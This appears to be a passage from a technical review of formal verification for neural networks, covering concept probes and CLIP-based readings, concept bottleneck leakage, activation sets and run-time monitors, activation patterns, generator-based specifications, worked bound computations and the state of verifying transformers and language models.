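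The monitor caught 63 to 74 per cent of the altered images in four of the five test sets. It caught only 10 per cent in the fifth, but that attack rarely fooled the network. The results for ordinary mistakes are harder to interpret. Hu and colleagues report a detection accuracy of about 80 per cent in their introduction, but their results put the overall share of mistakes caught at 16.3 per cent. They also list a rate of at least 50 per cent for every class, which is impossible if the overall rate is 16.3. They tested on about 40 mistakes, or four per class, so none of these rates is very reliable.

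*CAFD* (2026), a method for finding faults, also fits a linear map from each network to CLIP's embedding space and uses it to extract concepts from unlabelled test images.

None of these methods establishes that the head uses a concept, since an activation can score high for wheels without that affecting the output. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by erasing concepts. The method translates an activation into CLIP's space, changes it as little as possible so that its cosine with the chosen concept directions becomes zero, translates it back and runs the head. It looks for the smallest sets of concepts that preserve the network's answer when all the others are erased, and for the smallest sets whose erasure changes the answer. For some photographs of ships, keeping only "harbour"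 preserved the answer, which suggests that the network relies on the background.

Vocabularies of 150 to 300 concepts have far too many combinations to test them all. Canizales and colleagues therefore assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the answer away from the original one. Under this assumption, one run of the head is enough to check whether a given set preserves or changes the answer. They support the assumption with experiments, so the guarantee depends on that evidence. More than one set of concepts may also be sufficient to preserve an answer. For correctly classified cars, one of their algorithms found an average of about 548 sufficient sets per image.

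CLIP places images and text in separate regions of its embedding space, so they also subtract the average image embedding from each image and the average text embedding from each caption before comparing the two. Mangal and colleagues define their readings without this step, so one concept could score higher than another on almost every image just because its captions lie closer to images in general.

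### Networks with named concept units

The head of a concept bottleneck model receives only the values of named concept units, so a specification can refer to those units directly. For example, it could require that the output is not "cat" whenever the unit for wheels is at least 0.8 and the unit for ears is at most 0.2.

This makes the verifier's task much easier. If there are 18 units, each with a value between 0 and 1, the covered set can be every combination of 18 such values. No image can produce anything outside this set, so a proof covers every possible input and needs no run-time monitor. But the set includes combinations that no image produces, such as a high value for every concept at once, and these can make a proof fail.

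*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) explains that many recent bottleneck models no longer need concept labels. The developers of these models get a list of concepts from a language model and use CLIP or a similar model to link the concepts to images. The link then depends on captions, as it does for Mangal and colleagues.

### Leakage

Units often carry information beyond the concept they are named after, which researchers call leakage. Suppose the unit for wheels has a value of 0.9 on trucks and 0.7 on cars. With a threshold of 0.5, the unit correctly detects wheels on both, but the head can use the difference in values to tell trucks from cars. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in its unit for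 "young" and uses it to predict the class "male".

No unit in that model is named after a team, so a reader of the specification would assume that teams cannot affect the output. A proof about the named units could be correct even though this assumption is false. Leakage also undermines requirements about why the model gives an output. A proof that the output is "truck" only when the unit for wheels is high does not show that the head responds to wheels, because it may respond to other information encoded in that unit.

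Leakage does not lower a model's accuracy, as Debole and colleagues point out, so it is easy to overlook. Researchers measure it by comparing the units with the true concept labels. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines task leakage as

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

where C is the true label for a concept, Ĉ is the unit's value, Y is the correct output, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. So a unit leaks if it reveals more about the correct output than the concept itself does. Units can also leak information about each other's concepts.

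*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports two leakage scores for four designs, each from one training run. Both scores are zero when the units carry no information beyond the concept values. For task leakage, a standard bottleneck scored 0.052 and a variant called ProbCBM scored highest, at 0.108. Another variant, ECBM, scored 0.002 because it predicts the output from the image rather than from its concepts. Its low score is therefore no reason to trust a specification over its units, since constraining them would not constrain the output.

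The scores are also estimates. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) validated their leakage measure mainly on synthetic data and found that its stability depends on the type of classifier used to compute it.

Tapli and colleagues found a more basic problem in many recent bottlenecks, which use one linear map from the activation to the units and another from the units to the classes. If the matrices for these maps are W₁ and W₂, the class scores are W₂W₁a. The product W₂W₁ is itself a single matrix, so with enough units, whatever their names, the model can match any linear classifier applied directly to the activation. When Tapli and colleagues replaced the concepts with random strings such as "yeoxs" or with terms from Roman law, the linear bottlenecks still reached over 85 per cent accuracy on a task with 100 classes. A verifier could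 prove properties of a unit named "yeoxs" as easily as of one named "wheels".

Adding a ReLU to the step that computes the units made accuracy depend on the names. Accuracy was then about 25 percentage points lower with random strings than with relevant concepts. Accuracy with random strings was still far above the 1 per cent expected from guessing among 100 classes, so units with meaningless names still passed on a good deal of information.

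One partial remedy is to round each unit to 0 or 1 before the head uses it, as in the "hard" bottlenecks that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes. The values 0.9 and 0.7 for wheels would both become 1, and the head could no longer use the difference. Rounding also makes verification easier, because 18 rounded units have only 262,144 possible combinations and a computer can try them all. Some leakage can remain, since a unit may make errors that depend on the class, such as indicating wheels in most photographs of ships.

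Other designs give the head a side channel of extra unnamed units, which help recover lost accuracy. A specification that constrains only the named units must then hold for every value of the unnamed ones, which may be impossible to prove.

### Translating words into pixels instead

Elboher and colleagues also start from ordinary language, but they translate it into regions of pixels, such as a bird's beak, rather than into activations. Their detector draws a box on the photograph, and the method asks the user to approve the box before verification starts. A person can see whether the box surrounds the beak, but can't tell by looking at a direction in a 512-dimensional space that it means "wheels". If the user rejects the box, the result is "unknown".

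This approval matters because the detector is often wrong. Elboher and colleagues tried four settings, combining a detailed or minimal description of the object with a strict or loose detection threshold. The 55 per cent success rate mentioned earlier came from the loose threshold, with either description. The strict threshold located the object in 23 per cent of cases with the detailed description and 38 per cent with the minimal one. At least one of the four settings succeeded in 83 per cent of cases, but reaching that figure would require someone to check up to four results for each photograph and pick a correct one. Concept directions and concept units do not have to be checked for every image, but a mistake in one affects every proof that uses it and is much harder to notice.

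## Choosing the activations that the proof covers

Engineers have to choose the covered set S without knowing every activation the network will produce in use. A set that contains every activation any input could produce is usually so large that the verifier finds violations at activations no real input would cause. Drawing S tightly around recorded activations lets more proofs succeed, but a real input may then produce an activation outside S. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes most attempts to specify correctness as depending on the "data manifold", the distribution of inputs that a network will meet in operation. Nobody has a formula for that distribution, so every choice of S is a substitute for it.

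### Bounds computed from the input range

To cover every activation that an input image can produce, engineers can start with each pixel's range, usually 0 to 1, and propagate these ranges through the early layers.

This method produces too large a set partly because it loses the relations between entries, as in the earlier ReLU example. Suppose the early layers turn a single input x, between 0 and 1, into the activation (x, x + 0.1). The first entry ranges from 0 to 1 and the second from 0.1 to 1.1. A set built from these ranges includes (0, 1.1), which no input can produce because x would have to be both 0 and 1.

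An exact method would exclude this activation, but it would still include activations from unrealistic inputs. The permitted pixel values allow random noise and the textureless images that experts rejected, and the network can produce the activations that these inputs cause.

### Boxes and difference bounds

Cheng and colleagues therefore build S from the activations of the training images. The simplest such set is a box, which keeps each entry between its lowest and highest recorded values, but a box can contain activations unlike any in the data. For example, if the training images produce the activations (0, 0.1), (0.5, 0.6) and (1, 1.1), the box allows 0 to 1 for the first entry and 0.1 to 1.1 for the second, so it also contains (0, 1.1). The made-up head from earlier has the steering output a₂ − a₁, and anything above 0.5 is far left. Its output is 0.1 for all three recorded activations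 but 1.1 at (0, 1.1), so the verifier can't prove that the head never steers far left.

The proof succeeds once S also limits the difference between the entries. In the recorded activations, a₂ − a₁ is always 0.1. Adding this as a constraint excludes (0, 1.1) and keeps the output at 0.1. Real data would give a range of differences, but the proof would still hold if that range stayed below 0.5.

Cheng and colleagues found that boxes alone were often too loose for the Audi network, so in some cases they also recorded the smallest and largest difference between neighbouring neurons. Each limit is a linear inequality, which their solver can handle directly. A layer with 512 neurons has 130,816 pairs but only 511 neighbouring ones, so the extra constraints add little computation. However, the order of neurons in a fully connected layer is usually arbitrary, so two closely related neurons may be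 far apart, and then the limits between neighbours constrain them only loosely.

Another way to tighten S is to use several boxes. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) groups the training activations of each class and draws a box around each group. In its small example, the activations of one class lie between 0 and 0.04 in the first entry and between 0.27 and 0.39 in the second. Those of the other class lie between 0.3 and 0.52 in the first entry and between 0.45 and 0.51 in the second. A single box around both classes would have about seven times the total area of the two separate boxes, and most of it would contain no data. A verifier can check the boxes one at a time, as Mangal and colleagues did with their class and group boxes on RIVAL10. The regions that Kezins and colleagues draw around harmful prompts also come from data.

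### The run-time monitor

A proof over a set S derived from data applies only to inputs whose activation lies in S. A run-time monitor checks this for each new input. The network already computes the activation, so if S is a box, the monitor only has to compare each entry with a stored lower and upper limit.

An alarm means that the activation is outside S, so the proof does not apply to this input, though the output may still be correct. Without an alarm, the proof applies, but the input may still be unusual. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) illustrates this with two neurons whose usual values form a tilted ellipse. A point outside the ellipse can still lie within each neuron's normal range, so a box monitor raises no alarm.

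The proof still holds at an unusual activation inside the box, because the verifier has searched the whole box. But the link between the probe's reading and the concept can be weaker there, since a probe trained on ordinary activations may give a meaningless reading. A monitor that checks only whether activations are inside the box will not warn that the probe has missed the concept.

Henzinger and colleagues use their boxes to detect inputs from classes the network never learned, and a box that is too large lets some of those inputs through. For a proof, though, a larger box is better as long as the proof succeeds, because it covers more inputs and causes fewer alarms. When ordinary inputs set off alarms, Henzinger and colleagues recommend enlarging the box if the activations are just outside it. They take activations far outside as a sign of insufficient training. If the box is also the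 set a proof covers, engineers have to repeat the proof after every enlargement.

Unnecessary alarms can be a practical problem. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) reports unexpected difficulties with a monitor on a laboratory race track, although such monitors had worked on standard image collections. Adding validation data to enlarge the set of activations did not solve the problem. To prevent alarms caused by small disturbances, the paper proposes constructing the set so that no input within a chosen distance of a training input can trigger an alarm. However, this gives the verifier a larger set to cover.

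The system also needs a safe response to an alarm and enough time to carry it out. At ten frames per second, the rate in an example from Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers three metres between camera frames.

### Patterns of active and inactive neurons

A covered set can also restrict which neurons are active. A ReLU neuron is active when its output is positive and inactive when it is zero. An activation pattern specifies which neurons must be active and which must be inactive, and leaves the rest free. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) introduced a monitor that stores the patterns of correctly classified training images and warns when a new input produces a pattern not stored. In one example, the network classifies a scooter as a car, but the unfamiliar pattern triggers a warning. Frequent warnings suggest that the inputs have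 changed since training.

Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) used patterns as specifications in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*. They worked mainly with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For each digit, they included a neuron in the pattern if it was in the same state on at least a share δ of the training images of that digit. They then used the verifier Marabou to check whether the network classifies every input that follows the pattern as that digit. The pattern can include neurons from all the hidden layers, and a proof covers every image that follows it, however far that image is from any training image.

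Local robustness proofs cover much less than proofs over activation patterns. In one example, the network misreads an adversarial image as an 8, although it differs from a training image of a 1 by at most 0.2 in any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The robust region around that training image must therefore extend less than 0.2 in each pixel. A test image whose closest training image is this same 1 differs from it by about 0.53 in at least one pixel, so it lies outside the region. An activation pattern can include both the training image and the test image while excluding the adversarial one.

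Patterns also make verification easier. If a pattern requires a neuron to be active, its ReLU passes its input through unchanged, and if the pattern requires it to be inactive, its output is zero. Either way, the verifier has to consider only one case for that neuron instead of two.

The parameter δ determines how many neurons the pattern restricts. With δ = 1, the pattern includes only neurons that behave the same way on every training image of the digit. The pattern for the digit 1 then covers 1,124 of the 1,135 test images of that digit. However, for any two digits, Geng and colleagues could construct an input that follows both patterns. The network cannot classify such an input as both digits, so at most one of the ten patterns could guarantee that the network predicts its digit.

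With δ = 0.99, the patterns include more neurons, and Geng and colleagues proved that no input follows more than one of them and that the network classifies every input that follows the pattern for 1 as a 1. This pattern covers 959 test images of 1, or 84 per cent. That is the highest coverage of any digit, although their abstract gives it as the figure for MNIST. Coverage of the other digits ranges from 71 per cent for 8 to 82 per cent for 9. Coverage can fall well below 99 per cent because each neuron may exclude up to one per cent of the training images, and different neurons exclude different images. With δ = 0.9, the pattern for 1 covers only 11 per cent of its test images.

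The method was less successful on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Geng and colleagues combined patterns with a limit on pixel changes and checked only one wrong class per image. They tested seven images for which a small permitted change could cause an error. Using patterns with δ = 0.9, they proved three of the seven safe against that class for changes of up to 0.12 per pixel.

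### Smaller patterns that cover more

Many of the restrictions in a pattern are unnecessary, and removing them enlarges the set that the proof covers. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, remove restrictions one neuron at a time. They rerun the verifier after each removal and restore the restriction if the proof fails or takes more than five minutes.

| Digit | Neurons restricted, original pattern | Neurons restricted, reduced pattern | Test images covered, original | Test images covered, reduced |
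|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 751 | 480 | 71.5% | 98.8% |
| 1 | 745 | 491 | 70.1% | 98.6% |
| 4 | 712 | 506 | 75.2% | 97.5% |

The network has four layers of 256 neurons, so even the reduced patterns restrict almost half of its neurons. The original pattern for 1 has 70 per cent coverage here but 84 per cent in the earlier paper, so the improvement is smaller if measured from the earlier figure. The reduced patterns still cover nearly all the test images.

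This procedure needs more than 700 verifier runs per digit. A version that removes random groups of neurons needs about 30 and still covers around 93 per cent of the test images. The verifier cannot handle VGG-19, a much larger image classifier, so Geng and colleagues could only estimate which of its neurons matter, and the resulting patterns are unproven.

### What a pattern does not name

These specifications need no probe and no concept labels beyond the class labels used in training. A computer can check exactly whether an input follows a pattern, so the condition itself has no concept link to test. But a list of several hundred neuron states does not correspond to a requirement that a person would write, such as "the road bends to the right". Geng, Wang and colleagues leave the interpretation of individual neurons to future work.

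The earlier paper suggests its pattern as a candidate for a machine-checkable definition of the digit 1 in MNIST. This goes too far if it means that every image following the pattern must show a 1, because the proof establishes only how the network classifies those images. For δ = 0.99, three test images of other digits follow the pattern for 4. If the network provably classifies every image following that pattern as a 4, then it misclassifies those three, unless their labels are wrong.

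A pattern can still be useful in a specification about a named concept. Engineers could use the pattern to define the set of activations that the proof covers, which would exclude unrealistic ones, and use a probe as the condition that identifies the bend. They would then have to test in the usual way whether the probe tracks the concept.

### Sets drawn by an image generator

With an image generator, a few meaningful numbers can describe realistic inputs. Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, tested a network that estimates a car's distance from a lane marking. They trained a second network, the decoder, to turn a distance and an angle into the image the car's camera would record. The training data were 10,000 images from a driving simulator, reduced to 16 by 16 pixels in black and white.

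The verifier analyses the decoder and the distance estimator as one network. The network's input is the true distance and angle, so the verifier can check whether the estimate is within 0.25 metres of the true distance. Serrano and colleagues divided the range of distances and angles into 400 cells and checked each one. They proved this bound in 218 cells (55 per cent), found counterexamples in 56 (14 per cent) and got no answer in 126 (32 per cent). The checks took 208 hours, with up to five cells checked at a time. Each counterexample includes a distance and an angle, so engineers know which physical situation to investigate.

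In a second experiment, the decoder had an extra input, learned from the data, that controlled the width of a break in the line. Even with the tolerance relaxed to 0.5 metres, the verifier proved the property in only 37 per cent of 242 cells.

Serrano and colleagues describe this as correctness "modulo the learned decoder". The proof applies to a real image only if the decoder can produce that image from the car's actual distance and angle. In the first experiment, the decoder can almost never do this exactly. It has two inputs, so its outputs form a surface of at most two dimensions within the space of 256-pixel images, and a slight change to one pixel usually moves an image off that surface. To cover real images, the proof would have to include a margin around the decoder's outputs, and engineers would have to check that real images fall within it.

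A decoder can also fail to generate the variation that engineers want to test. In *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023) point out that the network may then wrongly appear insensitive to that variation when verified. For example, if a decoder never generates faces with glasses, a proof over its images is no evidence about how the network handles such faces. The decoder also adds many neurons to the proof.

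Hanspal and Lomuscio remove the decoder from the proof. They attach an invertible encoder at a chosen layer, which maps each activation to a point in a latent space where nearby points should represent similar images. Engineers choose a set in that space, for example the path between the points for a face and its mirror image. Because the encoder is invertible, the verifier can run it backwards to obtain the corresponding activations, and then only has to check the head. A decoder is still needed to train the encoder and to turn counterexamples into pictures.

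They compared the two designs on 100 queries about whether a face-photo classifier gives a consistent answer when the head is flipped. With a decoder in the proof, the verifier proved 61 queries for the smallest decoder and none for the largest. With the invertible encoder, it proved between 88 and 99, and each proof took less than three seconds on average. The invertible encoder makes the proofs require much less computation, but proving more queries does not mean that it gives stronger guarantees, because the two designs define different covered sets.

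The encoder reads the network's activations, so anything the early layers discard is also missing from the latent space. The path between two images in that space may also miss the intermediate poses. Hanspal and Lomuscio test for this by generating images of those poses and measuring how far their encodings lie from the path. Decoded counterexamples also need checking. On the face photographs, the classifier still misclassified only 34 per cent of them, but a short search nearby then found a valid counterexample in every case.

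### Empty proofs

A proof is empty when nothing in the covered set meets the specification's condition. Suppose S is the tighter set from the steering example, where a₁ lies between 0 and 1 and a₂ is always a₁ + 0.1. The classifier from the earlier example outputs "right bend" when a₁ − 0.5a₂ is at least 0.3, which happens on S whenever a₁ is at least 0.7. If the threshold were 0.5 instead, nothing in S would meet the condition, because a₁ − 0.5a₂ is at most 0.45 on S. The verifier could then prove both that the head never steers far left on a right bend and that it always does.

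Engineers can use the verifier to search S for an activation that meets the condition. If there is none, the proof covers no cases. An activation that the search finds may still be unrealistic. For example, the plain box around the same data contains (1, 0.1), where a₁ − 0.5a₂ is 0.95. This point meets the condition with the raised threshold, even though no recorded activation does. Engineers should therefore also count the held-out inputs (real inputs not used to build S) whose activations lie in S and meet the condition.

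Geng, Wang and colleagues note that some complete activation patterns correspond to no region of the input space, so a proof about them covers no inputs. For example, if one neuron computes ReLU(x) and another computes ReLU(−x), no input makes both active, and a verifier can prove anything about a pattern that requires both to be active. A pattern assembled one neuron at a time could contain such a conflict. Hundreds of test images follow each of the MNIST patterns built with δ = 0.99, so those patterns are free of such conflicts.

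Coverage has to be measured on held-out data, because a box contains all the activations used to build it. The held-out data should also come from the conditions in which the system will operate. Images from the same stretch of the A9 would show little about how often the Audi network's activations leave S on other roads.

High overall coverage can also hide a gap in the cases the specification is about. If 98 per cent of held-out images lie inside S and strong right bends make up 2 per cent of the images, all of those bends could be outside. Engineers should measure coverage separately for inputs that people have labelled as showing the concept. This is especially important for a specification that only bounds a reading, because it has no condition to check. If S includes only activations from honest answers, a proof that a deception probe stays low on S covers no deceptive answers.

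The size of S helps identify sets that cover little more than the data used to build them, such as the boxes around single activations in the RIVAL10 study. But volume can be misleading in high dimensions. Geng, Wang and colleagues estimate that reducing the pattern for 0 made its region about 10⁸ times larger. They calculate volume by multiplying the region's widths along all 784 pixels of an MNIST image, so an average increase of about 2.4 per cent in each width is enough to produce that factor. The rise in test coverage from 71.5 to 98.8 per cent is much better evidence that the larger set includes more real images.

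## Proving a bound on a reading

To prove a bound on a reading, engineers can add the reading to the network as an extra output. For a linear probe, they add one unit that computes w·a + b and leave the original weights unchanged. The requirement that the probe's score stay below t is then a condition on an output, which an existing verifier can check as it would a limit on a steering angle.

### Writing the query

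Many verifiers accept queries in a language called VNN-LIB. Its first version could refer only to the input and output of a single network, so engineers who wanted to constrain anything else had to build it into the network. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe two such cases in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. For an aircraft-taxiing controller, the permitted range of the output depended on the input, so the engineers added a connection that copies the input into the output. A requirement for a power grid needed sines and cosines, which the language lacked, so the network had to compute them.

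*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a new version of the query language, in which a query can name a hidden layer and constrain its entries directly. Engineers can then write the probe's weights into the query and verify the same network file they deploy. A query can also refer to several networks at once, as the method of Xie and colleagues requires. In the 2026 competition, verifiers handled most queries in the new language but fell back on the old version for constructs they did not support. Adding an extra output to the network is therefore still the option most likely to work.

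### Starting from activations or from inputs

The amount of computation a proof takes depends mostly on how many layers lie between the covered set and the numbers in the specification. To bound a linear reading over a box of activations, the verifier has to analyse only the reading, and a one-step formula gives the exact worst case. If the specification uses the reading as a condition on the output, the verifier must also analyse the head, which may be a single layer or half the network.

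Proving a bound over inputs involves every layer up to the reading, so it is easier when the reading comes from an early layer. A property of the head is easier to prove when the reading comes from a late layer.

Robustness verifiers already compute much of what is needed to bound a probe's score over a region of inputs. Banerjee, Singh and Singh (2023) point out in *Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks* that the shape such a verifier computes at the last hidden layer gives each neuron an interval that contains its value for every input in the region. Putting these intervals into the probe's formula gives a valid bound on its score. Running the verifier on the network with the probe attached usually gives a tighter bound, because separate intervals lose the relations between neurons.

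### A bound worked by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and one layer:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The activation is (h₁, h₂), and a probe gives the reading r = h₁ + h₂. The claim is that r never exceeds 2.5.

With ranges alone, x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2 and x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1. So h₁ is at most 2, h₂ is at most 1, and r is at most 3. This does not prove the claim. The bound is loose because h₁ reaches 2 only when both inputs are 1, while h₂ reaches 1 only when x₂ is 0.

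The claim would be false over the box of activations with these ranges, because the reading is 3 at the point (2, 1), which is in the box even though no input produces it.

To get an exact answer, the verifier splits the problem on the sign of x₁ − x₂. The first ReLU needs no split because x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so h₁ always equals x₁ + x₂.

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ = x₁ − x₂ and r = 2x₁, which is at most 2.
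- If x₁ ≤ x₂, then h₂ = 0 and r = x₁ + x₂, which is also at most 2.

Every input falls into one of these branches, so r never exceeds 2 and the claim is true. The reading is a linear expression within each branch, and x₂ cancels out in the first, a cancellation that the ranges could not show.

A relaxation avoids splitting by replacing a ReLU with straight lines that enclose it. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU never rises above the line from (−1, 0) to (1, 1), so h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. Adding h₁ gives

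r ≤ 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5 ≤ 2.5.

This is just enough to prove the claim. The stricter claim that r never exceeds 2.2 is also true, but the relaxation cannot prove it because the relaxed bound reaches 2.5 at the input (1, 1). The actual reading there is 2, so this input is not a counterexample.

"Not proved" therefore differs from "false". The claim that r never exceeds 1.9 is false, because the input (1, 0) gives h₁ = 1, h₂ = 1 and a reading of 2. Running the network on that input confirms this.

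Branch-and-bound combines relaxation with splitting. *Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025) describes a version in which the verifier first computes a relaxed bound. If the bound doesn't prove the property, the verifier looks for a real counterexample, and if it finds none, it splits the problem and repeats these steps on each part. One split is enough to prove the limit of 2.2, since both branches have a maximum of 2.

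Koller and colleagues reduce the number of splits by discarding inputs that the relaxed bound has already shown to be safe. In the example, the relaxed bound exceeds 2.2 only for some inputs with x₁ above 0.8 and x₂ above 0.4, where x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.6. Redrawing the line over this narrower range gives r ≤ 1.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.15. This new bound is at most 2.15, which proves the limit of 2.2 without any split.

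Twenty undecided ReLUs, instead of one, could produce about a million branches. Koller and colleagues note that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. An exact verifier would eventually settle any such query, but in practice it often reaches a time limit and returns "unknown".

### The same query as an integer programme

The mixed-integer method that Cheng and colleagues used on the Audi network turns the split into a variable δ, which must be 0 or 1:

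0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1

h₁ = x₁ + x₂

h₂ ≥ 0 and h₂ ≥ x₁ − x₂

h₂ ≤ δ and h₂ ≤ x₁ − x₂ + 1 − δ

h₁ + h₂ > 2.5

These constraints force h₂ to be 0 if δ is 0 and to equal x₁ − x₂ if δ is 1. The last line describes a violation of the claim, so any solution to the programme is a counterexample. If there is no solution, the query is "unsatisfiable" and the claim is proved. Solvers generally do not accept strict inequalities, so an engineer would instead maximise h₁ + h₂ and compare the answer, 2, with 2.5.

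If δ can take any value between 0 and 1, adding the two upper limits on h₂ gives 2h₂ ≤ x₁ − x₂ + 1. This is the same line as in the relaxation, so the relaxation is the integer programme without the requirement that δ be a whole number. The limits depend on the range computed for x₁ − x₂, so in a deeper network, loose ranges in one layer make the relaxation looser in the next.

### Encoding a sparse autoencoder feature

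A sparse autoencoder computes a feature by first computing p = w·a + b, with separate weights for each feature. The feature's value is p if p exceeds a threshold θ and 0 otherwise. The threshold is 0 in the simplest autoencoders and a positive number learned for each feature in others.

A feature stays at zero exactly when w·a + b ≤ θ for every activation a in the covered set. Proving this requires only a bound on a linear reading, as for a probe, so the verifier can leave out the other features and the part of the autoencoder that reconstructs the activation. In the worked example, a feature with p = h₁ + h₂ − 2.2 and θ = 0 stays at zero for every input because h₁ + h₂ is at most 2. The separate ranges of h₁ and h₂ would allow p to reach 0.8, so they can't prove this on their own.

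A condition such as "if the feature is active, the output is safe" also needs only one inequality, p > θ. A limit on the sum of two features' values is harder, because each value jumps from 0 to just above θ when its feature becomes active. The verifier then needs a 0-or-1 variable for each feature whose state is undecided.

Some autoencoders keep only the k largest features and set the rest to zero. A feature can then be zero because k others are larger, and those k may differ across the covered set. If the autoencoder also sets negative values to zero, engineers can avoid comparing features by proving the stronger claim that p is never above 0.

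### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Many verifiers treat a network as a function of exact real numbers, but computers run it with rounded ones. A reading that provably stays below its threshold in exact arithmetic could still slightly exceed it when the network runs. Roy and colleagues allow such proofs only if whoever writes the query declares its numbers as "real" and so accepts the risk. It is sensible to leave a margin between the reading's proved maximum and the threshold.

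Verifiers can also contain bugs. In the 2026 competition, the organisers counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed verifier that were wrong or lacked a required counterexample, and one from the winner. Another entrant, SobolBox, answers "unsatisfiable" on the basis of sampled outputs, and these answers are unsound according to its own description. Running the network is enough to check a counterexample, but there is no equally simple check for a proof. Ladner and colleagues therefore hope to eventually require verifiers to supply proofs that other programs can check.

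### How large a network verifiers can handle

The competition's benchmarks give a good idea of what engineers now attempt from the input side.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs that vary |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 |
| Image generators with a distance estimator attached | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 |
| Residual networks for CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
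| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 |

Parameter count is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. In some queries about VGG-16, only one pixel can change, which leaves most of the ReLUs in a fixed state. In the image generators, only five numbers vary. The vision transformers are tiny, with two or three layers of three attention heads each, and their designers replaced the usual layer normalisation with a simpler operation to make verification feasible. Each pixel may change by at most 1/255, and the networks classify only about 60 per cent of unaltered images correctly.

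The sentence classifiers are the closest of these to language models. A separate model, Sentence-BERT, converts each sentence and its paraphrases into embeddings, and a box encloses them. The verifier analyses only a classifier with 128 hidden units that takes these embeddings as input, so the proof does not cover Sentence-BERT.

The winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. It relies mainly on linear relaxation and branch-and-bound, and uses integer programmes for smaller networks. Its high success rate partly reflects the choice of problems. In a separate test on six image classifiers trained to be provably robust, it hit the 1,000-second time limit on 2,994 of 60,000 queries, including 14 per cent of the queries for one classifier.

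### Why attention and depth loosen the bounds

Transformers contain attention layers, which pass information between tokens through parts called attention heads (a different sense of "head" from the head of a network). For each token, an attention head computes scores by multiplying the token's query vector by the key vectors of the tokens it can attend to. The softmax function turns the scores into positive attention weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of the tokens' value vectors. Attention is harder to bound than an ordinary ReLU layer because it multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values, all of which can vary with the input, while a ReLU layer multiplies varying numbers only by fixed weights.

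Suppose an attention head takes a weighted average of two tokens that both have the value 10. Its output is always 10. If a verifier bounds each weight between 0.3 and 0.7 and treats the weights as independent, it can prove only that the output lies between 6 and 14.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this error by requiring the weights to add up to 1. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) attributes the difficulty of verifying transformers to softmax attention, and gives a method for finding the exact worst case of a weighted sum when each score has a known range. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) argues instead that the difficulty is in the scores. Its method efficiently computes the exact worst case for an attention head when the query is fixed, but the problem is NP-hard if the query also varies within a box, even with two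 tokens. The results are compatible because *Vertex-Softmax* starts from known score ranges and does not track how the scores and values vary together.

Ataei also proves that methods that relax one operation at a time can add up worst cases that never occur together. The ranges in the worked example had this fault because they combined the largest h₁ with the largest h₂.

These errors also compound with depth. If every layer made the ranges 1.5 times too wide, they would be about 26 times too wide after eight layers. Layer normalisation, which rescales each activation to a standard size, limits the growth. Zhang and colleagues use the fact that, before the learned scaling, no normalised entry can exceed √(d − 1), where d is the number of entries. For the 768 entries in GPT-2 small, a language model from OpenAI, this limit is about 28 times the typical size of an entry. The limit holds for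 every input, but it is rarely tight enough to prove that a probe's reading stays below a useful threshold.

*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes the verification of transformers as still at a very early stage.

### What is provable for language models

For large language models, a verifier can prove only specifications that let it skip almost all of the network. One such specification bounds a linear probe or a sparse autoencoder feature over a set of activations at the same layer. This works at any layer and for a model of any size, because there are no layers between the set and the reading. Kezins and colleagues do this at the last hidden state of models as large as Llama-3.1-8B, which has about 100,000 times as many parameters as the competition's vision transformers.

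A specification that uses a reading as a condition on the output is feasible to verify if the reading comes from the end of the network. Suppose it requires the model to rate "no" above "yes" as the next word whenever a probe's score is at least t. In models like Llama, the final normalisation divides both words' scores by the same positive number, so it doesn't change which is higher. The comparison is then linear in the last activation, as the comparison of two cosines was, and a linear programme can check it over a box. But if the probe reads layer 16 of 32, the verifier must analyse the 16 transformer layers after it, and current methods can't give useful bounds over a set of any practical size.

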